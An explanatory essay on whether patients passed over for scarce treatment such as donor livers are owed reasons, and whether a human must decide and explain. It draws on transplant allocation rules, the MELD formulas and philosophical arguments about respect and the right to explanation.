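# Whether life-or-death allocation decisions must be explained by a human decision-maker

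## What is in dispute, and how scarce treatment is shared out

Hospitals run short of donor organs, intensive-care beds and sometimes blood. Someone has to rank the patients who need them, and a patient who ranks low may die. Doctors and committees do this today with the help of published formulas. Researchers have proposed handing part of the work to artificial intelligence (AI), which makes more pressing the older question in medical ethics of whether a patient who goes without is owed an explanation, and whether a human has to give it.

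Suppose a woman with cirrhosis is waiting for a liver. One becomes available at a nearby hospital and goes to another patient. Philosophers call her the decision-subject, the person a decision is about. She asks her transplant team why she did not get the liver.

### Three demands in one question

Her question may contain up to three demands: that she be given reasons, that a human being give them, and that this person be the one who made the decision.

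A hospital can explain an allocation decision without having a person write the explanation. Software could send a woman who was passed over for a liver her score, the score of the man who received it and the rule that put him ahead. Transplant Families, a patients' group, suggested simpler automated messages in its comment on *Require Patient Notification for Waitlist Status Changes*, a 2025 proposal from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American waiting lists.

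Suppose instead that a transplant coordinator telephones her and talks her through the ranking. A human has now given her the reasons, but a computer produced the ranking, using a formula that a committee had approved years earlier. Some philosophers think it matters a great deal that the person explaining the decision did not make it. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, distinguishes a doctor who makes and communicates a decision from one who merely reports an AI system's output, and argues that the second has not taken responsibility for the judgment.

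The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* gives one reason to insist on meeting the decision-maker. A person who has suffered serious harm may find it empowering to face the wrongdoer and say so, and speaking to a messenger is no substitute. However, this argument applies better to wrongs than to misfortunes, and if the rule was fair and the staff applied it properly, it is not obvious that anybody has wronged the woman with cirrhosis.

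A patient may not hear any reasons even when a human makes the decision. A surgeon can turn down a liver on her behalf and never tell her. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* also lists a right to explanation and a right to a human decision as separate rights.

### Who acts at each stage

It is also unclear which decision she is asking about, because allocating an organ takes a series of steps and different people act at each.

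The first step is setting the rule. In the United States, a specialist committee of the OPTN drafts the policy for allocating livers, and the network's board votes on it. *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing paper prepared by Cafarella, sets out the committee's case for its last major revision. The network's membership policies (OPTN, 2025) call for standing committees to include transplant hospitals, the organizations that recover organs, transplant coordinators, and patients, donors or their relatives. Health departments, professional bodies and hospitals write the triage guidance for blood and intensive care. Triage means ranking patients for treatment when staff cannot treat them all in time.

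HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a study in which Grace Lyden and colleagues used the records of 45,530 donor hearts to re-rank candidates under a proposed new urgency score. Of the patients who had received a heart, 67 percent ranked lower under the new score. The candidates it ranked first were sicker. Without a transplant, 15.7 percent of them died within six weeks, compared with 11.2 percent of those ranked first under the current system. A committee that adopted such a score would change most recipients' places before any doctor had considered them individually.

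The patient's own transplant hospital then evaluates her and decides whether to register her on the waiting list. It can also make her "inactive", which leaves her on the list but ineligible for offers. *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026), a rule from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, puts the kidney waiting list at over 90,000 people and the inactive share at 49 percent. Reasons for inactive status include a hospital stay, unfinished tests and missed dialysis, and CMS cites research in which patients misunderstood their inactive status. So an inactive patient may believe she is ranked too low to receive an offer when she is not being ranked at all.

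A computer ranks active patients in a "match run", which OPTN's *Calculate Median MELD at Transplant around the Donor Hospital and Update Sorting* defines as a process that filters and ranks candidates by medical compatibility and the allocation criteria for the organ. According to OPTN's *Current policy & guidance*, the first matches for livers generally go to the most urgent candidates at hospitals within a set distance of the donor, and the exact order varies with donor characteristics such as age.

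The transplant hospital then accepts or refuses the offer, a decision that again depends on a clinician's judgment. A surgeon may think the organ is too poor for the patient, or that the patient is too ill that week. Some hospitals also place patients on an "internal hold", meaning the patient stays active in the national system while the hospital temporarily stops considering offers for her. CMS thinks these holds make allocation less efficient, and hospital staff who commented on the OPTN proposal feared that stricter notice rules would encourage hospitals to use more of them.

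The standard liver score understates the needs of some patients, including some with liver cancer, so their doctors can also ask a national review board to replace the calculated score with an exception score. The exception score often comes from a formula too. OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect Sept. 25* (2025) explains that many exception scores are set relative to the median score at transplant around the donor's hospital, such as three points below it. These patients' scores therefore change from donor to donor, and nobody knows them until the match is run.

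The last step is telling the patient, which does not always happen. American hospitals must notify a patient when they list her, when they finish evaluating her and decide against listing, and when they remove her for any reason other than transplant or death. *Patient Notification QuickRef*, an older guide for hospitals, required each letter to explain in detail why the hospital was sending it. At the time of the 2025 proposal, OPTN policy did not require notice of a change to inactive status. Since July 2026 the CMS rule has required kidney hospitals in one payment programme to give their Medicare patients this notice. Within ten days, the hospital must state the reason, what the patient can do to become active again and whom to contact. It may send the notice by post or electronically, so a message filled in by software would apparently comply.

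The agency had also proposed telling patients about organs that their hospital declined for them. The AHA, the trade association for American hospitals, reports that the agency did not finalize those proposals after hospitals and others raised concerns. Patients are thus least assured of an explanation at the stage where an individual doctor's judgment matters most. Some patients may prefer it that way. Pesh Patel, a kidney patient, wonders about the declined offers and asks, "Is it better not to know?" in an account published by the National Kidney Foundation (NKF, 2025).

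### A formula that already ranks patients

The liver score is called MELD, short for Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* recounts that it was first built to predict deaths after a procedure that relieves pressure in the veins of the liver. Doctors then found that it also estimated the risk of death among people waiting for a transplant, and the United States adopted it for allocation in 2002. A higher score means a sicker patient and an earlier turn.

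The original version needs three blood tests. Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver does not clear, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. With "ln" for the natural logarithm, and bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Any value below 1 counts as 1, so that no logarithm is negative, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4.

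Suppose the woman with cirrhosis has a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5. Bilirubin gives her 5.24 points (3.78 × 1.386), INR 6.58 (11.2 × 0.588) and creatinine 3.88 (9.57 × 0.405). Adding the constant of 6.43 gives 22.13, which rounds to a score of 22. If the man who received the liver had the same bilirubin and INR but a creatinine of 3, his score would be 29. Her team can therefore tell her that he scored higher because his kidneys were in a worse state, and she can check the sum on a calculator.

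American hospitals no longer use this version. The OPTN added blood sodium in 2016 and planned the switch to the current version, MELD 3.0, for 13 July 2023. The formula, as *Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0 (MELD-3.0)* gives it, is longer:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

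If the woman's sodium is 130 and her albumin, a protein made by the liver, is 2.8, her score is about 28. A man with the same blood test results would score about 26.

The extra points for women correct the older versions of the score, which understated women's risk of dying on the list. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* traces this fault to creatinine. Women tend to have less muscle, and people with less muscle produce less creatinine, so their kidneys look healthier on the test than they are. The new version also lowers the ceiling on creatinine from 4 to 3.

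MELD 3.0 is only slightly more accurate overall than the version it replaced, MELD-Na. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ scores, reports a c-statistic of 0.869 for MELD 3.0 and 0.862 for MELD-Na. The c-statistic here is the chance that a patient who died within 90 days had a higher score than one who survived. A gain of 0.007 would hardly justify reordering a national waiting list, and the stronger argument for the change was fairness to women.

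Countries differ in how they prioritize patients for liver transplants. SCOT's *Liver Allocation Policy* (2025) in Saudi Arabia uses a version of the MELD score that includes sodium, while the United Kingdom ranks most adult patients by their predicted benefit from a transplant.

### Written scores and fitted models

MELD is a rule-based score that ranks patients using a formula with published inputs and weights. A machine-learning model also turns facts about a patient into a prediction, but its developers do not write out the rules for doing so. They fit the model to past cases, and the result may contain thousands of numerical settings that mean nothing to a reader.

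The distinction between MELD and machine-learning models is less sharp than it sounds, because statisticians also estimated MELD's weights, such as 9.57, from patient data. But MELD has few inputs, and anyone can read its weights, which stay fixed until a committee votes to change them. Some machine-learning models are fairly easy to inspect, while others are opaque, meaning that even experts cannot follow how the input leads to the output. Developers can add a post-hoc explanation, written or generated after an opaque model produces its output, but it may not match how the model produced that output.

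A fitted model can give a factor a weight that nobody chose, as a student project in Valencia shows. Xataka's *Dos estudiantes valencianos crean con IA un "Tinder" para los trasplantes* describes LiveR, a set of models that predict how well a donor liver would suit a patient. The students trained LiveR on a local hospital's historical records and found that it gave far too much weight to hepatitis C. New antiviral drugs had cut the disease's prevalence by up to 75 percent after 2015, but the records still reflected earlier years. Written formulas also become outdated. Although anyone can see and question MELD's weights, the review of American scores notes that its predictions have weakened as the causes of liver disease have changed.

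Conventional statistical calculators have reached the clinic, but machine learning in transplantation mostly remains in research, development or pilot projects. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, treat AI in liver allocation as a proposal. Bhat (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, reports enthusiasm among specialists for organ matching and risk prediction, but also continuing problems with data quality, fairness and getting a model built in one place to work in another. The dispute about machine decisions in transplantation is therefore largely about systems that hospitals might adopt, while the dispute about explanation also concerns the current process, which is run by people and published rules. In its comment on the notification proposal, the National Kidney Foundation wrote that patients commonly describe this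 process as a "black box".

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

"Why did he get the liver?" can also be a request for either an explanation or a justification. An explanation describes how a decision was in fact reached, such as "His score was 29 and yours was 22." A justification gives the reasons a decision is correct, whether or not anyone had them in mind at the time. "The patient most likely to die soon should go first" is an attempted justification, and test results cannot settle whether it succeeds. *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?* draws a related distinction between the factual side of such a decision, which includes diagnosis and test results, and the moral side, which concerns how people are treated and what they may be owed.

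Explanation and justification can succeed or fail independently. Before 2023, a hospital could have accurately explained a woman's low rank, including the role of creatinine, even though the ranking rule underestimated the danger she was in. A doctor who keeps a patient off the list out of dislike may cite a medical risk that really would rule her out. That risk justifies the exclusion but doesn't explain why the doctor made it. A patient who asks for "the reason" may want either account, and people who argue over what she is owed do not always say which they mean.

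The positions fall into roughly four camps. Susienka and others hold that in at least some high-stakes cases a human must make the decision, take responsibility for it and tell the patient, though Susienka's argument is mainly about generative and predictive AI, not older systems built from explicit rules. A second camp holds that patients are owed reasons they can understand and challenge, but that these need not come from a human. A third replies that patients are owed, above all, the best available decision, whoever or whatever makes it. The fourth places the main duty on institutions, which must justify the allocation rule to the public whose lives depend on it.

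## The view that a human must decide and explain

Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut, argues that a hospital can wrong a patient by letting an AI system decide her case, even if the system decides correctly. This objection would therefore remain even if engineers removed every bias and error and made the system's workings easy to follow.

### Susienka's argument

The argument has four steps.

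1. A person deserves recognition respect in decisions that put her life, liberty or health at stake. This is the respect people can claim simply as human moral agents, whatever their merits.
2. Recognition respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. That person must understand what it means for this patient's life, endorse it as right and take responsibility for it.
3. No AI system can bear the moral weight of a decision.
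4. So a patient whose case an AI system decides does not get the respect she deserves, even if human experts agree with the decision.

Suppose an AI system gives the liver to the man with failing kidneys, and every specialist who later reads the two files agrees with the choice. On this view, the woman with cirrhosis still has a complaint, because no human considered what going without the liver would mean for her and decided that she should go without it. In her abstract, Susienka writes that in some cases such a decision "would itself be an injustice".

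Susienka describes cases in which people such as doctors and judges, who already have duties to the person in front of them, stop carrying out those duties themselves. This can happen without anything going wrong, unlike the "responsibility gaps" philosophers already discuss, where a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

She argues for a right to a human decision in "at least some" high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones. She accepts that a society might reasonably choose AI where it is the best option overall, and that someone the courts have a history of treating unfairly might prefer an AI judge. She thinks something is lost even then, but a loss can be worth accepting, so her view might justify using an AI system that saved enough additional lives. She does not say how many would be enough.

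### What respect requires

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall introduced the term "recognition respect" in "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), where he distinguished it from appraisal respect, a good opinion of someone's character or achievements. A surgeon may think badly of a patient who kept drinking after a diagnosis of liver disease. He still owes her recognition respect, which means giving proper weight in his decisions to the fact that she is a person.

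Darwall's later book, *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), is about what people can demand of each other. If a man is standing on your foot, you could tell him that it hurts. That gives him a reason to move, but anyone else who could relieve the pain would have the same reason. You could instead tell him to get off because he has no right to stand there. Darwall calls this kind of reason "second-personal" because it depends on your authority to make the demand and on the man being accountable to you. Susienka cites only the 1977 article, though her account of how people hold one another responsible is close to the book's.

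Neither work is enough to establish step 2. A committee that writes a liver policy can give weight to the fact that every future patient is a person without knowing any of their names. Susienka's further demand, that someone attend to this particular patient, needs its own defence. The later book helps explain why an automated message may seem inadequate. The woman with cirrhosis cannot hold a formula to account, but she can make demands of her surgeon, the hospital or the committee that approved the formula. Darwall's account therefore supports giving her a person who must answer to her, but it leaves open whether that person made the decision.

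Susienka describes recognition respect both as owed to moral agents and as based on equal human worth. Her argument works better if equal human worth is the basis. A baby waiting for a liver or an unconscious patient cannot make demands of anybody, so parents or relatives have to make them on the patient's behalf. If recognition respect belonged only to people who were moral agents at the time, it would leave out some of the patients with the most at stake.

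### Reciprocity and trading places

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that people rightly care about how others reach a decision as well as about the result. In diagnosing cancer, accuracy may be all that matters, whether the diagnosis comes from a doctor or a machine. But he thinks something important would be lost if a robot judge sentenced criminals, even if its sentences were less biased. Citizens would no longer be judging one another as equals, and the defendant might not get reasons he could understand as justifying his imprisonment.

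Liver allocation partly resembles both cases. Estimating who will die soonest is like making a diagnosis, and most patients would presumably want the most accurate estimate available. Whether the sickest patient should go ahead of the one who would gain the most years is a moral question, and the United States and the United Kingdom answer it differently. Tasioulas's comparison therefore gives a reason to keep humans choosing the rule, but much less reason to object if a machine then makes the estimates.

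Tasioulas also thinks that some choices have several acceptable answers and no best one, because the values involved cannot be put on a single scale. Leaving such choices to people lets them exercise a valuable kind of autonomy. He admits that public decisions also need consistency, and an organ waiting list needs a great deal of it. If two surgeons ranked patients by different but equally reasonable values, a patient's survival could depend on which surgeon was on duty.

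In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview, Tasioulas describes the right to a human decision as primarily a right to have a human make the decision, not a right to appeal against an AI system's decision. A white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) proposes a broader version, which would prohibit AI from making certain decisions and allow people to opt out of others or appeal against them. Opting out would be difficult in organ allocation. A patient can ask for a human diagnosis without affecting anyone else, but a ranking compares patients, and a hospital cannot easily rank one by a surgeon's judgment and the rest by a model. An appeal is more practical, and liver patients in the United States already have something like it in the national board that reviews requests for exception scores.

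Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a more specific account of judging one another as equals. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be vulnerable to decisions of the same kind. A juror who convicts a defendant today could be on trial herself next year, and knowing this should affect how she judges. An AI system cannot go to prison, so they conclude, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

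Surgeons pass this test because they can develop liver disease and so could trade places with their patients, which an AI system could not. But the members of the committee that writes the allocation rule pass it too, since they or their children may need a liver one day, and any patients among them may need one already. The people who decide therefore still pass the test if a computer applies their rule to each case. A jury trial cannot be replaced by a rule that a computer applies, because the jury's main task is to judge one defendant.

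Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in another way. One benefit could be restraint. A human judge who knows she could stand trial has a reason not to be cruel or careless, while a machine with no interests of its own may not need that reason. The objection is strong if role-reversibility is only a safeguard, but weaker if being judged by someone who shares your situation is valuable in itself, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson seem to believe.

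Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) took the idea further in a second article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, arguing that role-reversibility makes mercy possible and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. This argument does not transfer well to medicine. A merciful judge can shorten one person's sentence without lengthening anyone else's, but a surgeon who gives a liver to one patient out of mercy takes it from another, who has done nothing to deserve losing it.

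### Equality as a relationship

Branford (2026), in *Dehumanising Borders*, makes a related argument about AI in border control. He draws on relational egalitarianism, the view that equality is mainly about how people treat one another and only partly about how much each has. He imagines two communities with identical resources, living under separate domes joined by a single passage. Only the first community controls the passage, and it lets its own members come and go while keeping the others out. Nobody is poorer as a result, but the first community has treated the second as inferior.

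Branford considers and rejects using AI to make borders more equal. AI might make it feasible to assess each migrant's circumstances properly, which would otherwise take an enormous amount of work. But he objects that AI systems are biased and cannot appreciate the moral context of an encounter. He also argues that even a system that worked perfectly would replace relationships between people, in which one person can recognize another as an equal.

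The second reason is close to Susienka's, but a waiting list differs from a border. Citizens use border controls to keep out people who have no say in the rules, whereas patients on a liver list are all subject to the same rule and none can exclude the others. Branford's argument would be more persuasive if the committee that wrote the rule left out the groups the rule disadvantaged.

Branford also has to explain who is in a relationship with whom. Individual border guards come and go, and he doubts that a system or a state can recognize anyone as an equal. He concludes that the important relationship is between migrants and citizens, who act through a chain of officials and institutions. Patients who need organs have a similar relationship with the public, on whose behalf the OPTN makes its rules. But if citizens can treat a stranger well or badly through a long chain of institutions, it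 is not obvious why adding a computer to the chain must make the treatment disrespectful.

Shany's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* adds the concern that letting machines decide people's fates may suggest, at least to some people, that machines rank above humans, since whoever decides another person's fate has power over that person. Whether a patient sees it this way probably depends on what she thinks the machine is doing. Few people feel that a pharmacy's ticket dispenser ranks above them, but a system that appeared to judge whether their lives were worth saving would be harder to regard as a tool.

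### Three possible grounds for the right

Linda Eggert, then a philosopher at Oxford, compared the ways to justify a right to a human decision in a lecture announced for 15 February 2024 (Magdalen College, *Calleva Lecture on the Right to a Human Decision*, 2024). She does not appear to have published the lecture, but the abstract is on OxTalks, the university's events listing.

Her first possible ground is human dignity, on which Susienka also relies. The second is the desire to have one's case judged by an agent who can grasp moral reasons and explain them, which is close to Tasioulas's concern about sentencing. The third is democratic. Having humans decide may be part of what it means for citizens to govern themselves, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue, and may also help them govern well.

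These arguments support different requirements. If the concern is dignity, a human may have to consider each patient individually. If patients want someone who grasps moral reasons, a doctor who understands the allocation rule and can defend it might be enough. If the concern is democratic, the public needs control over the rule, and it matters less who applies it in each case.

Eggert thinks the right can be justified, but with surprising difficulty, and she warns that it may give us "considerably more than we bargained for". The abstract does not explain what more it would give us, but organ allocation provides an example. Like a neural network, a formula such as MELD cannot bear the moral weight of a decision. If dignity forbids leaving life-or-death rankings to anything that cannot bear that weight, the objection applies to the current waiting list as well as to future AI. It would also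 apply to drawing lots between two equally sick patients, which many people consider fair.

Susienka largely exempts older systems built from explicit rules, but her argument does not seem to justify the distinction. She might say that people have endorsed the MELD formula and taken responsibility for it, but a committee could do the same for a machine-learning model after testing it. The members would understand the model less well, which is a good reason to be cautious about opaque models but not an objection to machine decisions in general.

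The second ground would also rule out many decisions that humans make. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) discusses the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who points out that officials often make important decisions, such as police stops and courts' refusals to hear appeals, without giving reasons. A surgeon who declines a liver offer without telling the patient does much the same. If patients have a right to a decision-maker who explains moral reasons, replacing the computer with a surgeon who gives no explanation would not satisfy that right.

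Eggert also suggests that broader principles of justice may often achieve more than an individual right could. For example, giving each woman a human decision-maker who applied the old creatinine-based score would not have corrected the score's fault.

### Whether the same machine treats everyone as equals

Susienka anticipates the objection that an unbiased machine would respect people as equals by treating them alike. She writes that putting everyone before an AI court would treat them the same, but without anyone recognizing them as human beings of equal worth in a vulnerable position.

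She is right that equal treatment is not sufficient for respect. A hospital that refused to answer any patient's questions would treat its patients equally but without respect. But this does not mean that the person who shows respect must also make the decision. A doctor who had not ranked the woman with cirrhosis could still sit down with her, take her fear seriously and defend the rule that put her second.

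Equal treatment also matters more on a waiting list than in court. A lenient sentence for one defendant does not require a harsher sentence for the next, but moving one patient up the list for a liver moves others down. If a surgeon gets to know the woman and moves her up because he sees how much she has to live for, the man in another hospital moves down. He has just as much to live for, but the surgeon has never met him. Seeing one patient as an individual can therefore mean ignoring another. Applying the same rule to everyone protects patients the surgeon has not met, which is a form of respect that Susienka's account leaves out.

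### Whether doctors' judgments are any less statistical

Susienka also writes, "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me." She objects that AI systems use data about large numbers of people, so a patient gets a prediction based on others who resemble her in a few respects.

When a liver specialist tells a patient that she has about three months to live, he too is relying on studies of similar patients and on those he remembers treating. MELD uses the same kind of inference, with the comparison written down. The complaint that such a prognosis is disrespectful therefore applies to doctors as much as to machines.

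Susienka supports this view by claiming that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case", which is too strong. Suppose 95 of every 100 patients survive one operation and 50 of every 100 survive another. A patient can't know from these figures whether she will live, but she would be foolish to ignore them when choosing. Susienka also says that the widespread use of big data for life-changing decisions is new. Statistical scores have ranked liver patients for more than two decades, although they use much less data than modern AI.

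The complaint is still partly right, because a formula uses only its inputs and a doctor may notice something else. MELD, for example, does not count the confusion that liver failure can cause, so a woman hospitalized for it three times may be sicker than her score suggests. She therefore has a claim to a review that checks whether the general rule fits her and can take new facts into account. A human may be the best reviewer today, but a model with more inputs could also catch some of what MELD misses.

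Tasioulas has a better version of the objection. He criticizes a book on inconsistency in human judgment for treating bail decisions as predictions of whether the accused will flee or reoffend. Judges also have to consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's dependents. Similarly, an estimate of when a patient will die, whether made by a doctor or a machine, can't determine how to weigh urgency against expected benefit.

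### If machines became moral agents

Step 3 of the argument is that AI systems cannot bear moral weight. Susienka accepts that they are agents in a thin sense, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she says they lack self-consciousness and emotion, and do not share the vulnerability that allows humans to feel compassion. She thinks this remains true of AI systems that can do more without supervision, because being better at a task is different from understanding what the result means for someone.

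*Moral Zombies* (Barrow, 2022) summarizes a more detailed version of this point by the philosopher Carissa Véliz. A moral zombie behaves exactly like a moral agent but feels nothing. It would not regret killing someone or be glad to have saved a life. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent, because moral agents must be able to choose their own values and be answerable to others, and both abilities require some experience of pleasure and pain. A zombie that took its foot off yours when you asked would only be following an instruction, since it could not understand why your pain gave it a reason to move. Véliz concludes that algorithms are not moral agents either and that it makes no sense to blame them.

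Barrow objects that nobody can observe sentience from outside. Véliz replies that nobody can prove that rocks are not sentient either, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that algorithms are. Barrow rejects the comparison because algorithms, unlike rocks, act on the world independently of people. His objection would matter a good deal if hospitals had to know that a decision-maker was sentient before letting it decide. But for now Susienka needs only the weaker claim that nobody has good reason to think current AI systems can bear moral weight, and Barrow's objection does not undermine that claim.

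If a future AI system were conscious and could feel the seriousness of a decision, step 3 would fail. Susienka writes that there would still be a question about whether humans should pass the responsibility to an agent without the obligations that humans have to one another. Some duties must be carried out by the person who has them. A man who sends a stranger to his father's funeral in his place has not done what he ought to, however sincerely the stranger grieves.

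A doctor's duties are less personal than a son's. Doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, and a patient has no complaint if the next doctor is competent and takes the responsibility seriously. If a conscious AI could accept the same duties, those duties alone would not rule it out, and Susienka would need to rely on shared vulnerability to exclude it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's test is clearer here, because an AI system that could suffer the effects of decisions like its own might pass it.

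A being can be a moral agent without being the patient's moral equal, that is, without having the same basic standing. Tasioulas thinks human dignity is compatible with a different kind of dignity in other beings, such as animals. He also thinks AI with general human-level intelligence would make the comparison harder, because humans' higher dignity has been explained in large part by their capacity to reason, though he regards this as highly speculative. The view that a human must decide therefore holds for current AI systems but is uncertain for possible future ones, unless it rests simply on the claim that the decision-maker must belong to our species.

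Susienka's emphasis on inner experience also raises a problem for human doctors. She writes that a life-changing decision about another person ought not to leave us cold, but an exhausted surgeon may feel nothing at the end of a long night and still decide carefully. If his lack of feeling wrongs the patient, then having a human decide is not enough to secure respect. It seems more plausible that he has not wronged the patient, and that careful attention and a willingness to answer for the decision matter more than feeling. A hospital can at least require surgeons to examine a case and answer for their decision, while it cannot require them to feel anything.

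### The effect on people who hand decisions over

Susienka's second argument is that people who have to apply a rule to someone in front of them keep asking whether the rule is right. She cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. If a machine applies the rule, fewer people have occasion to ask. Those who no longer ask, she argues, lose their moral abilities through disuse and stop feeling responsible for what their institutions do.

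Susienka connects this to the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy depended on every mature person helping to form the values that people live by. Citizens who believe their contribution makes no difference lose their sense of "effective responsibility". She fears that AI systems acting on our behalf would have a similar effect. She does not think that letting a human overrule the machine would solve the problem, because people may be reluctant to intervene.

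This is a prediction about how people will behave, and Susienka offers little direct evidence for it. The history of the liver score is mixed evidence at best. Specialists kept questioning and revising the formula after hospitals began ranking patients by it, and having it in writing probably helped. Researchers with national records could measure that women were dying slightly more often than their scores predicted, which a surgeon who sees a few dozen patients a year would struggle to notice. But doctors might stop questioning a model they could not inspect, which would make the loss of skill that Susienka fears more likely.

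Even if the prediction is correct, it does not give the woman with cirrhosis a right of her own. If hospitals should keep humans in charge because it is good for doctors and citizens, that reason applies even if she prefers the machine, and she cannot waive it. The second argument is therefore a better case for public policy than for an individual right, especially as Susienka expects most of the damage to build up as the practice spreads.

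### A human decision, a human explanation or both

Susienka writes that a person who does not get life-saving treatment deserves to have someone who appreciates the stakes both make the decision and communicate it. In her view, a doctor who merely reports an AI system's output does not endorse the judgment for this particular person or take responsibility for it. This requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because someone can endorse a judgment that began as a machine's recommendation, provided that he has really considered it.

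Four arrangements show where this leaves the woman with cirrhosis.

| Who decides | Who tells her | Does it meet Susienka's demand? |
|---|---|---|
| Her surgeon | Her surgeon | Yes, if he takes her situation seriously |
| Her surgeon | Software that writes the letter | Only in part, because nobody communicates the decision to her |
| An AI system recommends, and her surgeon examines the case and agrees | Her surgeon | Apparently, if he would have disagreed when he saw good reason to |
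| An AI system | A coordinator who reads out the result | No |

It may become common for a human to make a decision and an AI system to write the reasons, because AI systems can now produce fluent reasons for almost any decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses this practice in public administration, using the example of referees in Nevada, and asks whether thinking is a duty that officials cannot delegate. The concern also applies to surgeons. Having to write reasons can show someone that he has no good ones. If a surgeon decides in ten seconds and has software write a page of justification, a human has technically made the decision, but the patient has no assurance that the surgeon thought about it.

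The case for requiring a human to explain the decision is stronger than the case for requiring a human to make it. The first needs only Darwall's point that people can make demands of one another and the fact that current AI systems cannot be held to account. Providing a human explanation also takes nothing from other patients except some staff time. The case for a human decision needs the additional claim that respect requires individual judgment, which conflicts with fairness to the other patients on a waiting list.

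The conflict is sharper at some stages than at others. Susienka says her argument is strongest where an identifiable person already has duties to the individual. No doctor has such duties to every candidate in a national match run, but the woman's own surgeon has them to her when he decides whether to list her, makes her inactive or turns down a liver on her behalf, and he cannot say that he was only reporting a ranking.

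## The view that reasons are owed but need not come from a human

Susienka objects to a decision that no human made, however well it is explained. Other philosophers think a hospital wrongs the woman with cirrhosis if it doesn't tell her why she was passed over, whether a surgeon or a computer made the decision. They mostly ask for information, which software can supply. They disagree about why she is owed it, which affects what the hospital would have to tell her.

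### The interest in speaking up for oneself

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K., never tell him the charge and then execute him. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that opaque algorithms put many people in a broadly similar position. One of her examples is a scoring model that Washington, D.C., introduced to identify weak teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why, and their colleague Sarah Bax asked how officials could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

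Vredenburgh adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right limits what powerful people and institutions may do. On this view, such a limit is justified only if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, works better than the alternatives, and imposes no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". People need to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules and challenge mistakes. She thinks this matters most in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, where a few people hold the authority and knowledge is scattered. Organ allocation fits this description well, since committees, laboratories and surgeons each have some of the information and a patient with a failing liver can hardly avoid the system.

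Because the threat is opacity, and a bureaucracy can be as opaque as a neural network, the argument applies to today's waiting lists as well as to future AI.

Vredenburgh also has to show that people need explanations, not just evidence that something has gone wrong. She describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people don't have a lawyer for a father, and they cannot argue that a test is irrelevant until someone tells them why the employer thinks it is relevant. Similarly, a woman who knows only that her creatinine was 1.5 cannot object that the test understates kidney problems in women.

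Vredenburgh concludes that decision-makers must state the rule they applied and the main reasons for it. People who want to plan ahead also need to know what generally leads to the result they want. She does not usually require an account of what the decision-maker was thinking.

Useful explanations can be difficult to provide, because a short one may be too vague to use, while a detailed one may be expensive to write and impossible to follow. Vredenburgh proposes describing the rules in outline and giving people free access to experts who can help them. In Australia, the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their yearly income, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own cases.

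The free experts could be human or AI. Vredenburgh thinks the case for humans is stronger when an institution distributes harms, such as criminal punishment. When it distributes benefits, she thinks AI could answer most questions while human experts concentrate on appeals. She allows AI here partly because less is usually at stake in a single decision about a benefit. A liver is a benefit, but the decision about who gets one is plainly high-stakes, so her reasoning gives the woman with cirrhosis a fairly strong claim to a human adviser.

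Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, doubt that people have such a right. They argue that it would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of getting what people want from it. They think the cases in which only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision are too rare to support a right.

The history of the liver score partly supports them, since national records were needed to reveal the disadvantage to women, which explanations of individual scores had not shown. But such records do not help a patient who wrongly believes she is active on the list. She may be the only person with both the motive and the knowledge to notice that her hospital has lost a test result, and she needs to know that the missing result is keeping her from getting offers.

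### A patient who can do nothing with the answer

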